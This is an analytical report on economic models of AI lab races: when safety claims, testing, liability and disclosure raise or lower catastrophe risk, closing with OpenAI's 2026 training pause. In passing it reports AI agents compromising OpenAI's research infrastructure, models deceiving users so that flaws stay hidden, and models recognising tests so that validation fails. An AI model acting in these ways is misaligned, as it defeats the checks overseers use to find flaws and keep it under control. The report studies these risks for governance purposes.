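A false safety claim raises the risk because the labs skip more checks without becoming any safer in return. A true claim also raises it, unless the fix removes more than 75% of the risk.

In the original equilibrium, skipping ε more checking brings a lab a gain of 0.5ε and a loss of 0.5ε. If the labs believe in a fix of g = 0.25, the loss falls to 0.375ε because each skipped check seems less dangerous. The gain rises to 0.54ε because winning is worth more when the AI is more likely to work. Both changes push the labs to skip more. They stop only when winning has become so risky that the gain has also fallen to 0.375ε, which happens when they expect a 44% chance of disaster. By then, the extra skipping has cancelled the whole benefit of the fix and added further risk.

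The labs stop checking altogether at a *g* of about 0.43. Beyond that point they have no checking left to cut, so any further improvement in a fix that works reduces the risk directly. Total risk falls below its original level only when *g* is larger than the share of checking the labs did before they heard the claim, so labs that checked more need a better fix. With five labs, that share is 30%, so a true claim helps once it removes more than 30% of the risk.

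A safety report can make the race more dangerous even when the labs are properly sceptical of it. Suppose the labs hear that a fix removes half the risk, and they correctly give the report a 50% chance of being true. On average they expect the fix to remove a quarter of the risk, so they behave as if g = 0.25 and skip 58% of their checks. The risk is then 29% if the report is true and 58% if it is false. The average is 44%, which is higher than the risk before the report.

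The claim can affect even a lab that doesn't believe it. If only Lab A believes in a fix with g = 0.25, and Lab B knows this, A completes about 59% of its checks. B then cuts its checking from 75% to 70% to avoid falling too far behind. Overall risk rises from 25% to about 37% if the claim is false and 31% if it is true.

Enmity also makes a large difference here. At e = 0.5, the two labs complete all their checks until they believe a fix removes more than a third of the risk. Labs that care less about beating each other can therefore hear a good deal of encouraging news without acting on it too early.

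### When better safety makes a race riskier

People often take more risk when an activity becomes safer, which is called risk compensation. The added risk usually cancels only part of the benefit. Drivers with seatbelts may drive a little faster, but seatbelts still save lives. We should therefore be somewhat suspicious of a model in which a real safety improvement makes things worse.

*Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model of the trade-off between safety and performance that Modeling Cooperation, a group that models AI competition, worked on with Robert Trager. In this model, competition can wipe out the benefit of a safety breakthrough. Total risk can even rise, but only if the breakthrough improves safety at every level of performance and a particular formula determines the winner. Modeling Cooperation considers both assumptions restrictive and thinks such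 a rise is very unlikely in practice.

The extension above similarly assumes that the fix removes the same share of risk however much checking a lab skips, and that the winner depends on the difference between two scores. To test the second assumption, we repeated the calculation with a contest in which a lab's chance of winning equals its share of all the checking the two labs skip. With e = 1, each lab then skips 1/(3(1 − g)) of its checks. If the claim is true, the risk stays at 33% until g = 0.67, when the labs are skipping all their checks, and then falls. If the claim is false and g = 0.25, the risk rises from 33% to 44%.

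A reasonable change to the contest removes the rise in risk from a true claim, but the harm from a false claim appears in both versions. That harm requires only that labs skip more checking when they believe checking matters less, and that they have some checking left to skip.

The likelihood of disaster matters for the same reason. If skipping every check caused a disaster only half the time, the two labs in the original example would skip everything from the start. They would have no checks left to cut, so a false safety claim would change nothing and a true one would bring its full safety benefit. Modeling Cooperation similarly concludes that small safety improvements help most when companies are already pushing performance as far as they can.

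Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found a net rise in risk by another route. Two states learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, each state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster ends the race and is worse for both than losing. In one example with fairly low enmity (0.3), the cautious version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it. What the states do depends on the risk of the most powerful version:

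- Above about 20%, neither state deploys anything while one is behind, and they use only the cautious version if they draw level.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind still holds back, but the two deploy their most powerful versions if they draw level.
- Below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have.

Suppose researchers reduce the risk of the powerful version from 21% to 16%. The states then use it when they would otherwise have waited or used a version with a 5% risk. Reducing its risk below 16% does lower the total risk, because the states are already using the powerful version at every opportunity.

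The improvement in this model applies only to the most powerful version, and the result depends on a sudden switch from one version to another. Stafford and colleagues also assume that the states settle on the safest equilibrium when there are several, which real competitors might not manage. Still, labs do make some all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to release a model or switch off a monitor, and a modest safety finding could change one of those. If the finding were wrong and the true risk were still 21%, the labs would have given up their caution without any gain in safety.

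More enmity between labs makes the race more dangerous overall, but it also makes safety research more likely to help. Bitter rivals are already using their riskiest technology, so they have less room to respond to safer technology by taking more risks.

A more detailed model of AI labs gives a milder result. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three labs from the point where AI automates machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so labs that go faster have less of it when they reach each level of capability. In the main scenario, the labs use 50% of their computing power for capability research and take 18 months to reach the end point, with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

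In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same speed. But the labs speed up, devoting 61% of their computing power to capability research, and the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tested, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. Adding computing power to capability research also saves less and less time, which probably weakens the temptation to use safety gains to go faster. For example, cutting capability research from 50% to 25% of computing power delays the finish by only about four months.

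These numbers come from an illustrative scenario, not data on real labs, so the 26–34% range isn't a forecast. Still, the example of seatbelts would also suggest partial compensation, which is probably a better guess for a true safety claim. The labs in Gan's scenario are responding to real improvements, though. If they sped up in response to an improvement that didn't exist, they would have the extra speed without the extra safety.

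### How many labs are racing

In the 2013 model, adding labs makes the race more dangerous when no lab knows any lab's capability, including its own, and when every lab knows them all. The exception is when each lab knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than skipping checks. Only weak labs are then reckless, and adding labs makes a weak one less likely to win.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, and AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

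Their model also has a critical number of firms above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns negative, yet firms keep racing. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda's explanation that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms in this position may sincerely want regulation even while they race, since a rule for the whole industry would relieve the pressure on each of them.

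Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the industry has more or fewer firms than the critical number. With few firms, extra resources can make the race safer because firms spend some of them on safety. Automated researchers are one such resource, so if the result carries over, the same automated researchers could make an industry of two labs safer and an industry of ten more dangerous.

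Gan separates the reasons for racing by asking how much danger a month's delay must remove before a lab will accept it. The measure is cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of danger added up over the whole period. If the labs acted together, they would accept a month's delay that removed 0.0025 of it. A racing lab demands 0.083, or about two percentage points of catastrophe risk in the main scenario. With *N* labs, the general formula is

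N × r + κ(N − 1)π,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate (how much less a reward is worth if it comes a month later), κ is how strongly an early arrival improves a lab's chance of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's total value that goes to the winner. The first term grows with *N* because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second is the lab's fear of losing the prize, and it supplies 0.075 of the 0.083.

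That split partly reflects Gan's choice of κ, which was set so that three labs would spend exactly 50% on capability research. A better measure is how much of the extra catastrophe risk would disappear if labs didn't compete for the prize. The other cause of that risk is that labs don't bear the full cost of the danger they create, and the result depends on which cause is removed first. Averaged over both orders, competition for the prize accounts for 65% of the extra risk in the main scenario, and 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Both causes therefore matter a great deal.

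With two labs, capability research falls to 11% of computing power and the chance of catastrophe falls to 53%. With four or five labs, capability research takes up 95% of computing power, the maximum the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe is 81%. These figures assume that adding labs increases the danger only if it makes them go faster. If each new lab brings its own danger, individual labs may slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rises from one lab to five in every case Gan calculated.

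Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to being slower and safer, its rivals should slow down too. Gan finds a weaker response. If one of three labs almost stops capability research, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A rule holding all three to the same pace would reduce it to 6%. In some versions of Gan's model, where the prize is smaller, rivals respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

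The number of labs matters less if they share what they learn. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each one's research affects the danger for everyone, so all of them slow to the pace they would choose together. In the 2013 model, knowing how capable a rival is can make a race worse, but a lab with access to all its rival's work has no reason to fear falling behind. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, so their publications would have only part of this effect.

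### One race, one winner, one shared disaster

The 2013 model describes a single race in which each lab chooses its level of safety only once. Real labs compete over many AI models and can respond to their rivals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets two firms adjust their speed at every moment and finds conditions under which both go slowly. Deciding when to deploy a finished AI model is also a different problem from deciding how much checking to skip.

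Repetition can make matters worse, however, for a lab that is losing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when enmity is high and the weaker technology is good enough to win with, the danger can be greatest when one competitor is behind but still has a real chance of winning by cutting corners. That competitor can be more careful if it catches up, and it takes fewer risks if it falls hopelessly behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of the game ending after each further round. Falling behind led them to choose unsafe development. The players were not running AI companies, but the result makes it harder to dismiss the risk-taking in the mathematical model as an artifact of the mathematics.

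The assumption that one lab wins everything is also doubtful when several companies sell similar models. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), competitors share the market in proportion to their speed, and customers may abandon a team found to have ignored safety. As a rough example that is not from the paper, suppose an unsafe lab moves twice as fast as a careful rival, so it gets two-thirds of the market instead of half, but loses all of it if found out. If the chance of being found out is above 25%, the unsafe lab does worse on average than it would by being careful. But customers can punish a lab only for failures they can see, and a lab whose model deceives people successfully is unlikely to lose many customers over it.

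A race without a single winner isn't reliably safer, because each surviving lab can be a source of danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues modeled a race in which the loser's safety affects the outcome as well as the winner's, and found that labs take fewer precautions because each gets less of the benefit of its own care. In the two-lab example with no information, if both labs' systems contribute equally to the risk, each lab completes 37.5% of its checks instead of 75%, and the risk of disaster rises from 25% to 62.5%.

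Finally, under the model's assumptions, a disaster hurts every lab equally. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that sharing the risk can make players less careful. The harm from a failure falls on all of them whoever causes it, so it cancels out when each one decides whether to race.

For many failures, the lab responsible would suffer most, through lawsuits, lost customers or damage to its own systems. This reference changed the 2013 model so that a losing lab still gets 1 − e when the winner's AI fails. With no information, each lab then completes 1 − e + μ/n of its checks. With five labs, μ = 1.5 and e = 0.5, that is 80%, compared with 60% when the disaster is shared. Labs check more because losing is less bad when the winner's failure doesn't harm them. At e = 1 the two versions give the same result, since a losing lab gets nothing in either. Stafford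 and colleagues also modelled accidents that hurt only the state that caused them, and found that a safer technology could still make the race more dangerous.

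## When does it pay a lab to wait for validation?

A lab gains from waiting for validation when its test is likely to catch a flaw, when releasing a flawed model would cost the lab a lot, and when rivals can't take much of its market in the meantime. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) combines these conditions in one model, in which labs have already built an AI and only decide when to deploy it.

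### A lab with no rivals

The model has two periods. The lab's AI is unsafe with probability λ. A safe AI earns the lab 1 in each period of deployment. An unsafe one causes a catastrophe as soon as the lab deploys it, and the lab pays a liability of L. The total damage to society, D, may be much larger. The second period counts δ times as much as the first.

If the lab deploys at once, it learns during the first period whether the AI is safe, and it withdraws an unsafe one before the second. Its expected profit is

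(1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL.

The lab can instead spend the first period testing. The test never fails a safe AI, and it catches an unsafe one with probability β, the test power. If the AI passes, the lab deploys it in the second period and expects to earn

δ × [(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L].

If this is negative, the lab drops the product and earns nothing.

As an example with this reference's own numbers, suppose the risk is 10%, liability is 12 times a period's profit, and the two periods count equally. Deploying at once earns 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.60 times a period's profit. If a test catches 80% of unsafe AIs, waiting earns 0.90 − 0.24 = 0.66, so the lab waits. If the test catches only 30%, waiting earns 0.06, so the lab deploys at once. The two choices earn the same when the test catches 75%.

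In this model, the lab will skip a weak test because deployment is also a test, and the lab can be sure of its result. Deployment causes a catastrophe one time in ten, but the lab earns money while it learns.

Choi and colleagues find a cut-off for test power, β*, below which a lab never gains by testing first. To derive it, take a level of risk at which deploying at once just breaks even, so that λL = (1 − λ)(1 + δ). Substituting this into the profit from waiting gives

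δ(1 − λ) × [1 − (1 − β)(1 + δ)],

which is positive only if β is greater than

β* = δ/(1 + δ).

If the two periods count equally, β* is 50%. Suppose the test is weaker than that. If the risk is low enough for the lab to profit by deploying after a pass, it would profit more by deploying at once. If the risk is too high to deploy at once, a pass isn't strong enough evidence to change the lab's decision. The cut-off rises with δ because knowing for certain is worth more when more of the profit is still to come.

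A test with power above β* is worth waiting for only at some levels of risk. With a liability of 12 and a test power of 80%, the lab deploys at once if the risk is below 9.4%, tests first if it is between 9.4% and 29%, and never deploys if it is above 29%. A test with 60% power also exceeds β*, but the lab would still skip it at a risk of 10%.

A model's ability to recognise tests therefore makes the tests less reliable and reduces what a lab gains by waiting for them. In the earlier calculation from peralice's experiment, telling the model that its task belonged to a benchmark cut the power of a ten-run test from 98% to 52%. In the example here, a lab that waits earns 0.88 with the stronger test and 0.32 with the weaker one. A lab that knew its model could recognise the test would do better to deploy at once, even if it had no rival.

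Whether the lab waits long enough also depends on its liability, L, which is the amount it must pay if the AI causes damage D. If customers gain C from a safe AI for every 1 the lab earns, Choi and colleagues show that the lab's timing matches society's interest when L = D/(1 + C). If customers gain as much as the lab does, for example, the lab should pay half the damage. A lab that pays less will deploy too early.

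### Adding a rival

Now suppose two labs each have an AI with a 10% risk of being unsafe. The correlation ρ measures how far the two AIs share the same flaws. At ρ = 0 the risks are independent, and at ρ = 1 either both AIs are safe or neither is. Labs that deploy together split the market equally, and each pays half the usual liability if its AI is unsafe. If one lab deploys first and its AI proves safe, that lab keeps a share *k* of the market when the other enters. The first-mover advantage is the amount by which *k* exceeds one half.

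The table gives one lab's expected profit when liability is 12, test power is 80% and the risks are independent. The figures were calculated for this report from the paper's payoff formulas.

| | First mover keeps 80% | First mover keeps 55% |
|---|---|---|
| **Both labs wait** | 0.356 | 0.356 |
| **Both deploy at once** | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| **This lab deploys, the rival waits** | 0.434 | 0.227 |
| **This lab waits, the rival deploys** | 0.185 | 0.333 |

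The 0.434 is the expected payoff of a lab that deploys alone. If both AIs are safe, which has an 81% chance, the lab earns 1 in the first period and 0.8 in the second. If only its own AI is safe, which has a 9% chance, it earns 1.96 on average, because the rival's test usually catches the flaw and keeps the rival out of the market. Weighting these earnings by their probabilities and subtracting the expected liability of 1.2 gives 0.434.

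If the first mover keeps 80% of the market, each lab does better by deploying immediately, whatever the other does. Both therefore deploy and earn 0.345 each, although they would have earned 0.356 each by waiting. Competition creates this prisoner's dilemma, since either lab would have waited if it had no competitor.

If the first mover keeps 55%, each lab does best by copying its rival, so it is an equilibrium for both labs to wait and also for both to deploy. This is the stag hunt from the two-lab example. Choi and colleagues call the bad equilibrium, where both deploy, a race driven by "fear of missing out", since each lab deploys only because it expects the other to.

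In the bad outcome, the labs lose only about 3% of their profit, but everyone else loses far more. The expected damage to society is 10% of D if both labs deploy at once and about 2.2% of D if both wait, because the tests stop most of the unsafe AIs. The labs could therefore be nearly indifferent to a delay that cuts the expected damage by more than three-quarters.

Better tests make waiting easier to sustain. The following ranges are also this reference's own calculations.

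| What a lab should do | Test power 80% | Test power 100% |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait, whatever the rival does** | *k* below 53% | *k* below 69% |
| **Do the same as the rival** | *k* from 53% to 71% | *k* from 69% to 87% |
| **Deploy at once, whatever the rival does** | *k* above 71% | *k* above 87% |

If the first mover keeps 80% (*k* = 80%), a perfect test would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. When the first mover keeps more than 87%, the labs still race, but only to take the market, since they could learn everything by testing.

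Higher liability also encourages labs to wait. At *k* = 80% and a test power of 80%, the game becomes a stag hunt when liability rises from 12 to about 13, and above 15.6 each lab waits whatever the other does. However, no lab can pay more than it owns, so liability stops working as a deterrent when the possible damage far exceeds the lab's assets.

### How much does the first mover keep?

Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect a first-mover advantage. A lab that deploys a model collects prompts and corrections that help improve it. A lab with a better model can use it to build the next one faster. Customers who have adapted their work to one model find it hard to switch. Frontier models are also becoming so expensive that the market can support fewer companies.

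Customer data suggests that the advantage varies a great deal between releases. *State of AI* (2026) analyses usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models. When a model was the first to do an important task well, its early users tended to stay because they had built their systems around it. A model that arrived when existing ones were already good enough kept hardly any of its early users. If this pattern holds, *k* may be high for a release that can do something new but close to one half for one that only matches its competitors.

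Consumers also seem to favour the product they tried first. In the survey behind *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), ChatGPT users who had started with ChatGPT gave it an average satisfaction score of 4.16, compared with 2.82 among those who had tried another chatbot first. But the comparison covers only 139 people, and some who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have stopped using it before the survey.

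Business customers look less loyal. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that a new model on OpenRouter gains users quickly and reaches a stable level of use within weeks, and that many apps use several models at once. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the leading models and companies changed often, even though most firms did most of their work with a single model. A firm can rely heavily on one supplier and still replace it when a better one appears.

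Price differences are harder to interpret. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models handled about 80% of the text on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, while open models cost $0.23 and reached about 90% of the closed models' performance. The paper interprets this as a sign of switching costs, but switching is unusually easy on OpenRouter, so customers may just have wanted the better model. It also reports that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, so a large enough saving can overcome whatever switching costs exist.

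None of these studies measures how much of the market a lab would lose by waiting eight weeks, or accounts for the advantage a lab gets from using its own model for research. A lab that delays a public release but lets its automated researchers use the model keeps much of that advantage, so it loses less by waiting. But it is then relying on the unvalidated claim inside the company, where an unsafe model might also do serious harm.

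### Letting a rival go first

Labs can also wait longer than is best for their own profits. If two labs' AIs have the same flaws, one lab can learn whether its AI is safe by watching what happens when the other releases first. The waiting lab avoids liability if the rival's AI causes harm, and enters the market with a proven product if it doesn't.

If the two AIs in the example with a 55% first-mover share are instead perfectly correlated, each lab earns more by waiting, whatever its rival does. If the rival deploys, a lab earns 0.405 by waiting and 0.300 by deploying. If the rival waits, the lab earns 0.234 by waiting and 0.195 by deploying. Both labs therefore wait and earn 0.234 each, although they would earn 0.300 each if both deployed immediately. They would earn the same total if only one lab deployed immediately and the two shared the proceeds, but without such a deal neither wants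 to take the risk of going first.

Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry", but entry is insufficient only when judged by the labs' profits. In the example, waiting reduces the expected damage to society from 10% of D to 3.6% of D. They find that when the damage would be very large and the two periods count equally, society does best if neither lab deploys in the first period. A lab that waits out of self-interest to see what happens to its rival may therefore also benefit the public.

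This matters even when the flaws are only partly correlated. In the example, once the correlation is above about 0.22, a lab that sees its rival's AI fail will abandon its own AI, even one that has passed its test. Labs that use similar training methods, benchmarks and automated researchers could easily have flaws that closely correlated.

But similarity can also make racing more attractive. If one AI is safe, a closely related one probably is too, so a lab that waits will probably face an established competitor. With perfect tests, labs always race once the first-mover share reaches 87% if the risks are independent, or 83% if they are perfectly correlated. Similarity encourages waiting mainly when the labs' own tests are poor and the labs can learn from each other.

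The rival's failure also has to be visible. If its AI deceives users and nobody notices, a lab that waited will take the lack of bad news as a reason to deploy an AI with the same flaw.

### When a lab cannot undo the damage

In the model, a lab discovers any flaw within one period of deployment and can then stop the harm. In practice, a lab may not notice the flaw if the AI deceives its users well, and it can't recall published weights. Choi and colleagues note that the information a lab gains by deploying an AI has no value to the lab if it can't withdraw the AI.

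To cover the cases in between, this reference extended the one-lab model by adding *q*, the probability that the lab both discovers the flaw and stops the harm before the second period. If it fails, it pays the liability again in the second period. Deploying at once then earns

(1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL − δ(1 − q)λL.

In the original example, this is 0.60 if the lab can always stop the harm, zero if it can half the time, and −0.60 if it never can. The lab now deploys at once only if *q* is at least 25 percentage points higher than the power of its test. The cut-off β* becomes qδ/(1 + δ), which falls to zero as *q* does, so even a weak test can be worth waiting for when deployment is irreversible.

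A lab will reason this way only if it has to pay for the continuing harm. If its liability is a single payment of 12, it still expects to earn 0.60 by deploying at once, and it ignores the damage that follows. If the harm stays hidden, it may pay nothing. Irreversible harm should make a lab more patient, but under such rules it has no financial reason to wait longer.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider how quickly society should adopt a technology that some industries may be unable to give up later. They find that it is best to start where the possible damage is smallest and expand as time passes without a disaster. Suppose, for example, that there is a 30% chance that a disaster is coming, and that it would take five years to arrive on average. Under their belief rule, the chance falls to about 14% after five years without a disaster, and wider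 adoption becomes reasonable.

They also find that a faster-improving technology may call for slower adoption. A more capable technology can do more damage if it goes wrong, and when its future benefits are very large, a short delay takes away only a small part of them.

In their model, society learns about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans (2024) assumes the opposite in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (he is not the Gan whose racing model appeared earlier). In his model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy using the AI, so if nobody uses it, nobody learns anything. Waiting is then useless unless somebody can study the problem in a laboratory.

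For example, suppose the AI is harmful with probability 7%, full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period if it is safe and a net loss of 12 if it isn't, and the two periods count equally. By this reference's calculation from Gans's payoffs, society should adopt the AI everywhere at once if it can reverse that decision. If it can't, it should start at about 55% of full adoption, which gives it a fair chance of discovering any harm while limiting how much of it becomes permanent.

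Which assumption fits depends on the safety claim. If a flaw shows up on hidden benchmarks, a lab can find it without deploying the model. OpenAI's staff discovered new kinds of failure in its model for long tasks only by trying it out. That is closer to Gans's case and supports a small trial with the safeguards left on. But neither waiting nor a small trial will reveal a flaw that appears only when the model has a real opportunity to do serious damage.

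### The winner's curse

The analysis so far assumes that labs know how likely their AI is to be unsafe. In practice, each lab has to estimate this from its own noisy evidence, and the lab with the most favourable evidence is likely to move first. This creates what auction theorists call the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder for something of uncertain value has probably overestimated it.

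Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information disclosure in preemption races*, show how the curse affects a race to use a new idea. Several firms consider the same project, which is either good or bad. The first to invest pays a cost it can't recover and earns a reward if the project is good, while the others get nothing. As they wait, the firms run their own tests, which may eventually expose a bad project but never wrongly reject a good one. A firm that finds out the project is bad gives up, and its rivals may or may not hear why.

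Suppose labs A and B are considering the same fix for deception, which has a 50% chance of working. If it doesn't work, each lab has had a 60% chance of discovering that through its tests by now. Lab A has found nothing wrong, so it puts the chance that the fix works at 71%. Each lab plans to act today unless it has found a problem, and if both try to act, a coin toss decides which is first.

If the fix works, B is still in the race and A wins half the time. If it doesn't work, B has probably found out and dropped out, so A wins unopposed. This makes A more likely to win when the fix doesn't work. When A wins, the chance that the fix works is only 61%. If A needs 70% confidence to break even, it should not have acted, even though its own evidence seemed good enough.

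A lab that understands this will wait longer when its rivals keep failures private. It can't learn from their tests, and it can't tell whether a quiet rival is still checking or has given up. Suppose a lab's tests take eight weeks on average to expose a bad fix, and the other numbers stay the same. By this reference's calculation from the paper's formulas, the labs act after 3.4 weeks without bad news if all failures are public. If failures are private, neither acts before 6.8 weeks, and each has an even chance of planning to wait more than 10.8 weeks. The labs choose their dates at random because a rival could act just before a predictable date.

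Labs would each know more if they all published their failures, but Bobtcheff and colleagues find that publication doesn't change firms' welfare if the firms are equally matched and the winner takes everything. The firms use the extra information to act sooner instead of becoming more certain. Competition pushes them to act as soon as they expect to break even, which in the example is at 70% confidence. About 43% of bad fixes end up in use whether failures are public or private.

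The result depends on competition. If someone else set the date when the labs acted, public failures would help because the labs could use them to become more certain. Publishing negative results is therefore most useful when the labs also have a reason or agreement to wait.

The paper also finds that a planner who fears bad investments more than the firms do would prefer that failures stay private, because firms then invest later. This is a rather weak argument for secrecy in AI safety, because the same share of bad fixes still gets used, only later. The delay would be valuable if outside researchers used it to validate the fix, but nobody in the model does this.

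A rule that makes every lab disclose more can lead a lab to test for less time if the labs disclosed different amounts before. Suppose Lab A publishes none of its failures and Lab B publishes half. A learns from some of B's failures, but B learns nothing from A's. B therefore takes longer to become confident, and A can keep testing longer without falling behind. If a regulator tells each lab to publish another half of its failures, A publishes half and B publishes all. B then becomes confident sooner, so A has to act sooner to stay ahead.

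Suppose the labs need 60% confidence to break even and second place is worth nothing. The disclosure rule then moves the earliest date they might act from 3.2 weeks to 2.2 and cuts their combined expected profit by 18%. But if the reward for second place is more than about 14% of the reward for first, the rule raises their profit. AI labs usually share the market, so disclosure probably lowers profit less often than the winner-take-all case suggests. It is most likely to lower profit when one release would be the first to do something customers badly want. These figures cover only the labs' profits, and a rule that reduces those profits could still be worthwhile if it protected other people.

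### One false all-clear among five labs

People can be overoptimistic even when they have no desire to win. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who all want the best for everyone and can each take some action alone. If the action is harmful, one person who misjudges it is enough to cause the harm, and this becomes more likely as the group grows.

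Suppose a safety fix is bad, and each lab has a probability *p* of wrongly concluding that it works. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one of *N* labs gets a false all-clear is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Even a fairly good test that catches 80% of bad fixes misses 20% of them. If each lab independently tests a bad fix and acts on its own result, the chance that at least one lab is misled is 36% with two labs and 67% with five.

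One solution is for each lab to demand stronger evidence than it would alone. In an example from the paper, a project is as likely to be good as bad, and errors in estimating its value are about as large as the true differences in value. A single decision-maker should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero. With two decision-makers, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, at least 1. But as the number of labs grows, competition tends to push them to accept weaker evidence.

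Bostrom and colleagues also suggest sharing evidence, following existing laws and customs, or taking a majority vote. If five labs each had a test that caught a bad fix 80% of the time, and they acted only when at least three tests gave an all-clear, the chance of using a bad fix would fall from 67% to about 6%. But this works only if the labs make different mistakes. If they all rely on the same benchmark and the same AI reviewer, they may all make the same mistake. If their errors were perfectly correlated, the chance would be 20% with or without a vote.

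Scientists have agreed to pause research before. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium lasted until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for continuing.

One objection to deferring to the majority is that people who ignored it have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought this was wrong. They reply that we may remember such people's successes better than their failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. The objection also seems weaker for safety claims, because a lab that thinks everyone else is too cautious can usually publish its evidence and let others check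 it before the lab acts. Ellsberg could hardly have asked for a public debate about secret documents.

A false all-clear at one lab can also affect labs that made no mistake. In the example where the first mover keeps 55% of the market, each lab is content to wait as long as it expects the other to wait. If one lab wrongly decides that its AI is safe and prepares to deploy, the other earns 0.345 by deploying at the same time and 0.333 by continuing to test, so it will deploy too, even though its own evidence hasn't changed.

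## Have labs that waited lost ground?

OpenAI and the Chinese lab Moonshot both gave something up for safety in 2026, and neither fell far behind. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in the summer and cancelled a release in the autumn, but its best model was still second in a widely used ranking in November. Its revenue stopped growing that autumn, possibly in part because of the cancelled release.

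It is hard to tell from these cases how much of a lab's later position is due to waiting. A clean test would compare two similar labs, only one of which waited for validation, for reasons unrelated to how well either was doing. But labs tend to hold back when something has gone wrong, and their rivals release new models every few weeks.

Many people are confident that they know whether labs that waited lost ground. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports industry insiders' view that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety. It also cites Goldman Sachs's forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. That forecast explains why a lab would want to move fast, but it doesn't measure what any lab has lost by being slow.

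Precise but unsourced figures for how much labs have shortened safety testing also circulate and are best ignored. Such a figure means little unless its source names the model, gives the dates when testing began and ended, and compares the same tests before and after. Even a real reduction could be partly due to faster testing, since AI auditors can now do some of the work.

### OpenAI's summer pause

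On July 20, 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its closed-off training environments. It soon restored the service with many new restrictions, but paused reinforcement learning (RL) on its latest models for two weeks. It also blocked frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and then decided one workload at a time what could resume. Until August 6, most of the computing power for RL experiments with Astra, its most capable new model, went to testing safety and security improvements.

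More restrictions followed on August 7, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. At that level, a model could attack well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Astra could now run only in more secure environments, and many workloads had to stop until staff moved them there. On August 18, OpenAI acknowledged that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

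OpenAI later published figures showing that in the week after August 7, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the drop.

By this reference's own calculation from these percentages, Astra's share of all chips fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total fell by only 2%. If Astra had 100 chips before the new restrictions, it lost about 59, and the other models gained about 50. For 50 chips to be a 17.2% increase, the other models must have had about 290 before the restrictions.

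So OpenAI could restrict its best model without leaving many chips idle, which reduces what it loses by waiting. But the figures don't measure progress, and an experiment on an older model may be worth much less to the company than the same experiment on Astra. The figures also cover only the RL workloads that OpenAI analysed, and they start from a week when Astra's training was already well below normal.

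The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* draws a less comfortable conclusion from the same numbers, treating them as a measure of how much a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wants it to work. The restriction achieved very little if the aim was to slow AI development as a whole. But OpenAI's immediate aim was to keep Astra out of insecure environments, and running weaker models on the spare chips doesn't defeat that. The more easily a lab can redirect its chips, the less it loses by holding back one model and the less the restriction slows it down.

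OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the August restrictions. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got access first, and paying customers were due to get it within days.

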